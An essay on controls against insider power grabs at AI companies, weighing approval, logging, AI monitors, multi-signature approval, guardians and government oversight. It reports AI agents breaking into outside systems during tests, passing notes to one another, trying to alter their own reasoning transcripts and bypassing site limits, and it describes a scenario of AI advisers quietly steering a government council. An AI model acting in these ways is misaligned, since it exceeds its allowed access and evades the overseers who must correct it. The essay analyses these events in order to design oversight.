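*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, provides evidence about approval itself from four years of surveys of software teams, with more than 23,000 responses. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or committee released changes less often, took longer to release each one and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams did better if colleagues reviewed one another's work or if they had no approval process. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no measurable link with performance, as one would expect from the 2% version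 of the example.

Surveys like these cannot show that approval caused the delay, because a company may set up a committee after its systems keep breaking. They also measured accidental failures, and a committee that is useless at spotting bugs might still deter an engineer from inserting a secret loyalty, since the committee would have to approve the change.

Review by a second person need not take long. *Modern Code Review* (2018), by Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues, examined nine million code changes at Google, where almost every change needs a colleague's approval. The median change completed review in under four hours, compared with medians of roughly 15 to 20 hours that earlier studies had found for projects at Microsoft. Google's developers spent about three hours a week reviewing other people's changes. Review is fast partly because Google keeps changes small, typically a couple of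 dozen lines. A training run that occupies thousands of chips for a month can't be kept that small.

### Staff who know someone is watching

Logging doesn't make researchers wait, but it may change how they work. Their sessions with a model contain half-formed ideas, embarrassing mistakes, and probably some complaints about management. Researchers who expect a reviewer to read all this may stick to safe questions.

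In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein reported an effect of this kind at a mobile-phone factory in China. Workers had discovered faster ways to assemble phones but hid them when managers were in view, because explaining why they weren't following the official method was more trouble than it was worth. When Bernstein hung curtains around some of the production lines, their output rose by 10% to 15%. Only a few lines in one factory got curtains, and assembling phones has little in common with AI research. However, research depends even more on people trying things that look odd to outsiders.

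Evidence from a wider range of workplaces shows milder effects. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers and found that, on average, electronic monitoring barely changed performance and slightly increased stress. Workers minded less when the monitoring was less intrusive and employers were open about it. Much of that research concerns monitoring how hard people work. A log kept to catch power grabs has a narrower purpose, and a company could forbid managers to use it in appraisals.

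One form of self-censorship would defeat the purpose of the log. An engineer who sets up the chief executive's private sessions might want to ask a model whether the sessions are lawful or how to report them, but is unlikely to ask if the log goes to people who work for the chief executive.

American employers may generally monitor what staff do on company systems, while European employers face something closer to the proportionality test. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a sales engineer whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him. The court held that national courts should ask whether the employer gave notice, had a legitimate reason and could have used a less intrusive method. A company that told staff in advance that it logs sessions with its most powerful model, and searched the log only for particular warning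 signs, would have a reasonable answer to each question, but one that recorded every keystroke probably would not.

### What companies did in 2026

The incidents of 2026 do not suggest that internal controls were slowing the industry down. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that switched-off safeguards and too little adversarial testing were "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", though he did not say which ones.

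The companies had a legitimate reason to switch off the safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. Anthropic did the same and calls it standard practice for such tests.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. A follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some it should have covered. Staff discovered these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. In all four cases, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected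 it to the real internet.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, a little under 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further case as serious as the four already known.

If a company can take seven months to notice that its model broke into another organization, it could easily miss what an executive recently did with a model.

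By October Anthropic was reporting milder misbehaviour. According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around limits on what it could reach. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, but it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). Losing web access restricts researchers far more than a log would, because some tests are unrealistic without the internet.

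Delaying the company's next training run was a bigger sacrifice. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to other projects from work on pretraining (the first main stage of training), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and running finished models. That is more than twice the 50 researchers' worth of time that would be wasted in the example if every run needed approval.

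*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter there wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders cannot easily check.

The AI Futures Project thinks the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median of two to three days, but considers that slightly too low. The effect is probably small because research continues during the delay, so the model that Anthropic trains in January can use what its researchers have learned since November.

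Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using new models for capability research could have a larger effect if the company keeps it up. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days a hopelessly inadequate response to the danger.

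Forecasts like these depend heavily on their assumptions, but they suggest that a delay's place in the research process matters more than its length. Anthropic's training delay holds up one large run. The 14-day wait would recur with each frontier model, and a blanket approval rule would delay every experiment. If a 5% loss of researchers' time meant 5% less progress, it would set a company back about two and a half weeks a year, several times the estimated effect of the training delay. A 0.1% loss would set it back about nine hours a year. Both figures are probably too high, because computing power often limits AI research more than people's time does.

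### Losing ground to less careful rivals

A delay of a few weeks may still matter if a dangerous rival is close behind. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argues similarly that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going well when your company moves quickly but only 60% when somebody else does.

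Neither of them was arguing against controls on insiders, and Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down. But a critic of such controls could use the same reasoning. Suppose a control raises the chance of a rival getting there first by five percentage points. If a good outcome is 20 points less likely when the rival gets there first, the control lowers the chance of a good outcome by one point, which is a lot when the future of humanity is at stake.

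The answer then depends on whether the control shifts the race by five points. A log that nobody has to wait for would hardly shift it. Requiring approval for every run might, since the delay of two and a half weeks a year is about a fifth of a three-month lead. Rivals that accepted the same rule would lose similar amounts of time, which is a good argument for making controls compulsory across the industry, as Forethought recommends. Compulsory controls would not help against a foreign company that ignores them.

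The argument also depends on the leading company being the careful one. A company can take great care over misaligned AI and still have a chief executive who wants private sessions with its best model. If its insiders are dangerous, the 20-point gap shrinks and may reverse. Without logs, outsiders cannot tell whether they are dangerous, and every company in the race can claim that it should win.

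A company could also fall behind if researchers who dislike the controls leave for a rival. Amodei's account of hiring at Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that they would. He writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became much more interested in that practice after a few candidates cited it when turning down their offers. This is a chief executive's flattering account of his own company, and recruits might not be attracted by a practice that took up two hours of their week. But it suggests that at least some researchers would prefer an employer with controls.

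### Checking later, or by machine

Reviewing work after the fact avoids most of the delay, because the work can go ahead in the meantime. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that a company can review records at that scale without holding up experiments. But this kind of review can find problems months after they happen, as with the January break-in, which came to light only in August.

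The break-ins were also easier to search for than a power grab would be. A program can find every transcript that contains a web address, but a plan to win over wavering legislators may look much like a memo from the company's lobbyists. Reviewers could still find the chief executive's campaign request quickly if they read a sample of executives' sessions every day, and there are few enough executives that this would take little work.

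Automated checks could give prior approval much of the speed of logging. An AI monitor would read each request before the run began, approve ordinary ones within seconds and send suspicious ones to a person. A ten-second check adds less than 0.1% to a five-hour cycle, and the monitor would get faster as the research did.

The monitors are not yet good enough to do this alone. Chan told reporters that the AI tools that investigators used to examine records of the Hugging Face break-in were "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said that the agents had tried to modify their own reasoning transcripts, the text in which they work through a problem. A monitor may depend on that text. False alarms also take staff time. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of ordinary runs, a company with 2,000 runs a week has 40 false alarms to check. If AI agents start 200,000 runs a week, it has 4,000,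 and checking them at 15 minutes each would occupy 25 people full time.

A company could also put all the waiting before anyone starts using a new model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes letting people inside the company use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the developer files the model's digital fingerprint with an auditor. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version for a specific incident. Researchers would keep working with older models, so individual experiments would not have to wait. Unlike Anthropic's 14-day wait, the rule would block the chief executive's campaign request, but only until the period ended.

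Proponents of controls also have a reason to avoid slowing research. Forethought expects that leaders will find controls harder to remove if a company has implemented them efficiently and argued for them convincingly. In one of its scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers, and some staff want the system to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones. Managers defeat the proposal by arguing that it would harm productivity. As a result, the system will obey an instruction to put a secret loyalty into the next model, provided the instruction is legal.

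The managers in that story may not be plotting anything, and they may be right about productivity. But if a control makes every researcher wait four hours, a chief executive who wants to remove it for worse reasons can also argue that it hurts productivity, and much of the staff will probably agree.

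## Whether the controls give new power to those who run them

The people who read the logs, sign the approvals and choose the auditors gain some of the power that the chief executive loses, and nobody elected them either. A chief executive who wants to get rid of the controls could raise this objection, which is harder to answer than the one about productivity. No critic seems to have argued it at length about AI companies' internal controls, so this section largely reconstructs the case from what political theorists and lawyers have written about other kinds of guardians.

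### What administrators could do with their powers

Someone who reads the logs learns what the company's leaders ask its models, and people tell a capable assistant a great deal. A chief executive may have asked how to close a department, what to concede to a regulator, or whether the board will notice a health problem. Investors, rival companies and foreign governments would pay for this information, and an executive who wants the top job could leak the most embarrassing session. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI and its forerunner from 1924 until his death in 1972, kept private files on politicians. Many historians think the files help explain why no president dismissed him.

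Prior approval gives administrators more influence over the work itself. An approver who favours one research group can approve its training runs with little scrutiny and ask another group for more paperwork. Delaying the second group's runs works better than refusing them, because a delay leaves no decision to appeal. In the campaign example, an approver who supports the opposing candidate would rightly refuse the chief executive's request, but might then approve a similar request from a friend.

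The choice of auditors matters because auditors want repeat business. An administrator can hire a firm that seldom finds anything, or send a hostile one to examine a model that a rival's team built. A government with a say in the choice could insist on auditors from its own intelligence services. Whoever gets the job also gets access to the model's weights, and someone who can copy them can run the model without the company's controls.

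The broadest power the controls give is deciding what counts as illegitimate. Bribing an election official clearly does, but lobbying, campaigning and hiring former officials are lawful, and a power grab may begin with them. A reviewer who flagged every political question could stop a company from preparing its response to a hostile bill. A reviewer loyal to a group of directors could call the chief executive's plan to change the board a power grab. A government could press for a definition that covers helping the opposition but not helping the government.

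A company can grant some of these powers without granting the others. If it only logs its executives' sessions, the people who read the logs don't gain any power to approve or block what the executives do. The objection therefore applies to some controls much more than to others.

### Who guards the guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal raised an early version of this question when he asked who would guard the guards. He was writing a satire about husbands who set guards over their wives, and he thought a clever wife would start by seducing the guards.

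James Madison gave the best-known political answer in 1788, in *Federalist* No. 51, one of a series of newspaper essays defending the proposed American constitution. He argued that people need a government, and the government needs controls, because neither the people nor those who govern them are angels. A constitution therefore had to let the government control the governed and also make it control itself. Madison considered elections the main control on the government, but as an extra precaution he wanted separate branches whose members had as little say as possible in one another's appointment and did not depend on one another for their pay. He expected ambition to then lead officials to defend the powers of their own office. He thought the legislature was the strongest branch and wanted to weaken it by dividing it in two.

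The same reasoning gives a quick test for any reviewing body in an AI company: who appoints its members, who pays them, and what would they lose by giving in to pressure? A review team that the chief executive hires, pays and can dismiss does badly on all three questions, however honest its members are. The reasoning also suggests dividing control of the weights and the computing power before worrying much about the people who read logs, because whoever controls the weights and computing power holds the strongest position in the company.

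The economist Leonid Hurwicz addressed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He shared the 2007 prize for work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules under which self-interested people still produce a good result. Rules need enforcers because people may cheat, and the enforcers may cheat too. A second set of enforcers can watch the first, but then somebody has to watch the second. Hurwicz thought this chain could end with people who would enforce the rules on principle.

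A company could rely less on finding the right people by adopting something like Madison's arrangement, in which the parts of government check one another. If the board can dismiss the chief executive, outside reviewers can report on the board, and courts can punish reviewers who leak or lie, no one has authority over all the others. The arrangement stops working if one person quietly gains influence over two of these parties, which is easier to do in a company than in a country.

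### Guardians who do too much

The most developed modern version of the objection concerns boards. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) study "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override a company's investors for the sake of its mission and answer only to themselves. Critics usually say that such guardians will do too little, because they will give in to investors, founders and staff who own shares. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, because investors cannot dismiss them and no bonus scheme can tie them to a goal as open-ended as the good of humanity. They call the worst outcome "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

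Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board on which nine directors chose one another, and only those nine could remove one of their own. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled money and operations and appointed the chief executive. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private.

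In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, in order to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. The board had initiated the decision against Unilever's wishes. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the directors and Unilever fought each other in court. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the conflict, and its chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, so the board's decision led to the opposite of what the directors wanted.

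Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's 2023 board crisis in the same category. The directors risked wiping out the investors, the chief executive returned, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors. Anthropic is the only other company Fried and Reiter know of with such guardians, and a large majority of its investors could dismiss the guardians until its listing.

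Three companies is a small sample, and only two of them had guardians whom investors could not dismiss. Even if boards of that kind failed only 22% of the time, both boards in a pair would fail about once in 20 pairs. The record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in four as well as with near-certain failure. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they acknowledge that the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked for a long time.

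Each case is also less clear than the label suggests. OpenAI's investors were frightened for a weekend, but the company's value later rose to $852 billion. The independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to AI safety, which makes it harder to say that the directors defeated their own mission. Unilever's share price also fell for a different reason in January 2022, after news of its £50 billion offer for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer-health business, which it soon abandoned. Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried was an expert witness in private arbitration over one of the disputes.

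Unlike the paper's guardians, people who read logs don't decide how much profit to give up, but vague mandates cause the same problem for both. Ben & Jerry's written mission concerned matters such as sustainable farming, and its articles called that mission "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the mission, while the directors claimed it was part of their responsibility. A mandate to prevent "illegitimate power" would be at least as easy to interpret too broadly, and reviewers whom nobody could dismiss would be free to do so.

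If someone can dismiss the reviewers, the opposite danger returns: they may do too little. Fried and Reiter accept that Anthropic's "kill switch" made this more likely of its guardians, while making them less likely to do too much. For controls on insiders, the most important question is who has the power of dismissal. If the chief executive has it, the reviewers will probably do too little when the chief executive is the one attempting a power grab, which is when the company most needs them.

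### The power to block and the power to direct

The best reply to the objection is that, under Forethought's proposals, administrators can read, question, delay and refuse, but cannot tell a model to do anything. Taking control of a government requires getting many things done, which someone who can only say no cannot do. If an approver wrongly refuses a training run, the company loses that run, but a chief executive who misdirects a large AI workforce could do far greater damage that is much harder to undo.

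Someone who can block decisions can use that power to direct the company. An approver whose signature everyone needs can trade it for a budget, a promotion or a change in policy. An approver can also steer research by refusing selectively. If three research groups want the company's largest computing cluster and the approver rejects two of them, the approver has chosen which group's research goes ahead on it.

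The power to withhold approval can also protect an abuser. If an audit needs the signature of someone allied with the chief executive, that person can prevent the audit by refusing to sign. A sensible rule would require consent for the risky action itself but let authorized reviewers investigate, report and raise the alarm without anyone's permission.

Less obviously, the administrators' tools can also give them power. A few people cannot read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they will use an AI monitor that needs access to nearly everything. Whoever writes the monitor's instructions decides what the human reviewers notice. If the monitor is an unreleased model, and nobody logs the security team's use of it because it counts as security equipment, the company has given another small group the private access it wanted to take away from the chief executive. The reviewers' own sessions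 therefore need to be logged, and someone else has to read the logs.

### What extra signatures buy

The usual answer to an untrustworthy approver is to have several. As an illustration, suppose a company has three, each with a 5% chance of approving misuse, out of fear, greed or inattention, and a 5% chance of blocking a legitimate request. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one approver's error doesn't make another's more likely.

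If each of three approvers independently has a 5% chance of consenting to misuse, and two approvals are enough, misuse gets through about 0.7% of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725). If each also has a 5% chance of refusing a legitimate request, the chance of wrongly blocking one is the same, because two mistaken refusals are enough to stop it. Requiring all three to approve reduces the chance of misuse to about 0.01% (0.05³), but 14% of legitimate requests then fail (1 − 0.95³), because a single mistaken refusal stops them.

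| Rule | Misuse approved | Good request blocked | Corrupt approvers needed to pass anything | Corrupt approvers needed to block anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% | 3 | 1 |

At a company with 40 sensitive training runs a week, requiring unanimous approval would wrongly block five or six a week, while the two-of-three rule would wrongly block about one a month.

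Requiring unanimity also gives the most power to a single administrator. In the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, from the mid-seventeenth century, one deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Neighbouring powers could cheaply bribe a deputy to block a reform they disliked. Reformers abolished the rule in 1791, and within four years those neighbours had divided up the whole country.

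The low figures for misuse apply to a single attempt. If a chief executive could take the same request to a fresh panel ten times, the chance of success under the two-of-three rule would rise from 0.7% to 7%. Refusals therefore need to be recorded and shown to the next panel.

The weakest assumption in the example is that the approvers decide independently. Three approvers at the same company answer to the same boss and probably own shares in the company. Suppose each still consents to misuse 5% of the time, but in four-fifths of those cases the chief executive has pressured all three at once. The chance that misuse gets through is then about 4% under either rule. Requiring more signatures adds almost no protection, yet unanimity would still block about 14% of good requests if mistaken refusals remained independent.

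Collusion has a similar effect, because under the two-of-three rule two approvers who make a private deal can pass or block any request. Approvers may also make the same mistake without any pressure or deal, if they all read the same AI-written summary of a request and it leaves out the important part.

A company that wants the benefit of three signatures should therefore choose approvers who depend on different people, for instance one from its own staff, one appointed by the outside directors and one from another organisation. The approvers should see the original request as well as the summary. This costs more and takes longer than asking three of the company's own managers, so it makes sense only for a few very consequential requests.

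### Ways to limit the administrators

The simplest way to reduce the administrators' power is to give them fewer judgements to make. If a rule bars the chief executive from private sessions with unreleased models, a reviewer only has to check whether the log is complete, without deciding which political activity is legitimate. A rule about large amounts of computing power works the same way. The campaign request breaks the rule against private sessions whoever the candidate is, so reviewers should reach the same answer whether or not they favour the candidate.

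The people who run the controls will still have to use some judgement, and splitting roles limits what any one of them can do with it. One team can search the logs, another can decide whether a flagged session is a problem, and the board can decide what to do about it. The searchers need not know whose sessions they are reading. But some misuse shows up only as a pattern across many sessions, and people who each see a small part may miss it. A company could let one team follow a pattern once it has found a specific warning sign, as police do with a warrant.

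Cryptography can help protect the logs. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret key among several people so that any chosen number of them can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing. The organisation that manages the internet's address system uses this method to protect the backup of its most important key, which takes five of seven holders from around the world to recover. An AI company could encrypt the logs of its executives' sessions so that opening them required, for example, three of five holders, and give copies to outsiders so that nobody could quietly delete a log. This would do much to prevent snooping and blackmail, but three holders could still agree to snoop, and it wouldn't help with sessions that nobody recorded.

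Fixed terms stop a reviewer from collecting secrets for decades. After Hoover, Congress limited the FBI director to a single ten-year term. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the partner in charge of a company's audit step aside after five years. But a fixed term only limits how long a reviewer can serve, unless something also protects the reviewer from dismissal. President Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey in 2017, less than four years into Comey's ten-year term, while the bureau was investigating links between Trump's campaign and Russia.

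WorldCom is a good example of why internal auditors need a direct line to the board. Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit there, reported on most day-to-day matters to Scott Sullivan, the finance chief behind the false accounts. Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit that was about to uncover them. She went to the director who chaired the board's audit committee, and the company dismissed Sullivan within weeks. Professional standards for internal auditors now call for a direct line to the board. The same arrangement would suit the people who review how executives use AI models, provided the directors are not friends of the chief executive.

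Reviewers also need somebody to review them, as American surveillance law shows. Since 1978 a special court has had to approve the government's applications to monitor suspected foreign agents. Between 1979 and 2012 it refused about a dozen out of roughly 34,000. That figure understates the court's scrutiny, because lawyers often fixed or withdrew doubtful applications first. But the judges normally heard only the government's side. They approved all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. In 2019 the justice department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to the files, found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications that the court had missed.

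Inspectors general also show how such a system can fail. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one evening, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled eight months later that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the inspectors. A chief executive could similarly remove an inconvenient review team and call it a reorganisation. A company can arrange in advance for people outside the chief executive's control, such as independent directors or a regulator, to be notified automatically before any such change takes effect.

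These measures work fairly well against a snooping reviewer or a biased approver, but less well against someone powerful enough to replace the administrators. In a company, that person is usually the chief executive. If the government takes over running the controls, it may be a president.

### Government as the administrator

Forethought recommends that governments make the controls compulsory. A public authority has advantages in running them because it doesn't depend on the chief executive for its budget and can impose penalties. But 80,000 Hours points out that stronger government oversight of AI companies can make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so.

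One of its invented scenarios describes how the two might merge. In 2029 the United States puts all its AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years those advisers are quietly steering the council's decisions in the company's favour. The scenario is speculative, but a similar dependence already exists, since regulators rely on companies for much of what they know.

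The Nixon White House tried a cruder version with an ordinary tax authority. In September 1972 its lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service a list of several hundred supporters of the president's opponent and asked for investigations. The commissioner, Johnnie Walters, locked the list in a safe and did not act on it. Congress later tightened the rules on the confidentiality of tax returns. The attempt failed mainly because Walters refused, so it supports Hurwicz's point about people of principle as much as Madison's about institutions.

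In November 2026 Amodei, a chief executive, proposed the most detailed recent plan for giving government such powers. His proposed legislation would require companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that these evaluators are modelled on bank supervisors who work inside banks. The government could also block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

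Another part of the plan would make companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially, which would give it considerable power because the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If it added 90 days to one company's wait and nothing to its rival's, it could wipe out a three-month lead. A president could use this power to bargain for favours from a chief executive.

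Amodei's plan offers some protection against this by requiring decisions to block a model to follow a set administrative process, so that officials could not make what the essay calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports two further conditions that would leave some power outside Washington. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and people harmed by AI could still sue a company that had complied with the legislation. Lifland also supports the power to block, despite seeing "many huge problems" with it, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are hard to avoid while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

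The plan does less about misuse by insiders than its scope suggests. The evaluators would check a company's safety practices and risk controls, and the required assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security, but none of this clearly obliges a company to record what its chief executive asks a model to do. The plan would therefore give officials more power over companies without necessarily letting anyone see the campaign request. Legislators could close this gap, as they could in California's and New York's laws, by adding misuse by insiders to the required assessments.

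David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, made a different criticism. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, but the makers of the many small custom models that businesses use could not. Fixed costs do favour large companies, as Sarbanes-Oxley showed. But Parekh describes the framework as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, which would leave out most of the small models Sacks has in mind. His charge would be stronger if legislators extended the rules to small models. Some safety advocates might want that, since they have long warned about small models that anyone can download and alter.

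People had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture because it supported regulation, as Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that first proposed embedded evaluators. Amodei's sincerity doesn't settle much, because a well-meant rule can still help the company that proposed it. A better test for internal controls is whether a smaller competitor could afford them. It could easily afford to log a few executives' sessions, but perhaps not a full outside audit of every model.

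David Karpf, a scholar of political communication, worries that oversight will be too weak. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while it called for restraint. Amodei had compared independent monitoring by METR with bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He was responding to the September essay, and the November plan partly meets this criticism by asking for compulsory rules. But the power to impose serious penalties also gives others a reason to try to gain control of the supervisor.

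### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A conflict in 2026 showed how hard a government can press an AI company even without the powers in Amodei's plan. It began in negotiations over a $200 million defence contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports, and designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred it from government contracts. Anthropic sued in March.

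Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the designation, then blocked it permanently in August. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes Lin's finding that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed the government to "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views".

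Anthropic's victory was incomplete. The Pentagon had also designated the company under another statute, and MeriTalk reports that an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend those restrictions during that case. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said after a ruling in the company's favour that it was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. By June the department had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, and Lin's ruling did not require it to return.

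People who worry about AI companies have some reason to sympathize with the Pentagon's position. An elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to decide how the armed forces operate, and a company that could dictate terms to an army would itself be alarming. But the uses Anthropic refused were surveillance of citizens and weapons that need no soldiers, and soldiers who disobey are among the main obstacles to a coup. People may see the same contract clause as overreach by the company or as a check on the state, depending on which they fear more.

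Officials may use a power for something other than its original purpose. On Lin's account, the Pentagon punished a critic with a measure meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. Officials with the authority to block training runs could do the same, and the delay would hurt a company long before a court ruled. It would be safer to separate the body that learns about misuse from the agencies that buy AI and command troops. An independent body could receive reports from companies and share them with legislators from both parties, while only a court could order a company to stop. This would be slower than giving one agency all these powers, and for the campaign request an order might come too late, but disclosure would not have to wait for a judge.

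### Whether warnings start a scramble for power

Discussing the danger could also make it worse. If chief executives and officials come to believe that whoever controls the best AI will control the country, some may try to take control of it first, and others may do so only because they expect their rivals to. 80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans could backfire, and for now advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

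OpenAI's early history partly supports this. In a September 2017 email, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, co-founder Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that they both feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) One response to that fear was to build a competing laboratory, which added another contender to the race to build AGI.

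But the same email supports the reply. Sutskever wrote it for himself and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, to object to terms that would have given Musk control of OpenAI, arguing that Musk could then become the dictator. Because the founders had talked openly about the danger, two of them could point it out when it arose in their own company. The people best placed to seize power with AI have known about the possibility for years, so silence would mainly keep it from employees, legislators and voters, who are likely to object.

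The way to avoid a scramble is probably to give each contender less reason to fear the others. A chief executive who knows that independent people log and review every rival's use of unreleased models has less reason to strike first than one who has to guess. This favours controls that apply to all the leading companies at once and accuse no one in particular. It is also a reason to introduce the controls quickly once companies have agreed on them, because a long notice period would give anyone who wanted to use the models unmonitored time to do so before the controls began.

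## How to weigh the controls against an uncertain risk

Nobody knows how likely a power grab from inside an AI company is, but companies and legislators still have to decide whether preventing one is worth the delay and the extra power for administrators. Under cost-benefit analysis, a control is worth having if the reduction in the probability of a power grab, multiplied by the loss a power grab would cause, exceeds the loss the control itself would cause.

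### The break-even calculation

If a company spends $10 billion a year on research, and controls that slow the research by 2% waste the same share of the budget, the controls cost $200 million a year. Suppose a successful power grab would cause a loss of $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the United States produces in a year. The controls would then break even if they cut the yearly risk by 0.002 percentage points ($200 million ÷ $10 trillion = 0.00002), which is equivalent to preventing one power grab every 50,000 years on average.

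These figures are only illustrative, but they show why proponents like this kind of argument. But almost any control passes the test if the assumed loss is large enough. Many people would say that permanently losing self-government is far worse than losing $10 trillion, if it has a price at all. If the loss is valued at $1,000 trillion, the controls would be worthwhile if they prevented just one power grab in five million years, and closing down the whole research programme would be worthwhile if it prevented one in 100,000 years.

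Philosophers know this problem from Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a large enough reward. One answer is that a control could also cause the same enormous loss, by helping a less careful rival win the race or by giving an administrator the means for a power grab. If the loss is so large that $200 million hardly matters, the decision depends on whether the control lowers the total risk at all, and nobody can measure a rise or fall of one in five million.

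Counting only salaries and computing power leaves out the harm from delaying AI's benefits. A 2% slowdown delays research by about a week for each year it lasts. If AI would eventually save a million lives a year through better medicine, delaying all of that by a week would lead to about 19,000 more deaths. American regulators value preventing one death at a little over $10 million, so the delay would cost at least $190 billion. To break even, the controls would have to cut the yearly risk by about 1.9 percentage points, nearly a thousand times the reduction needed without counting these deaths.

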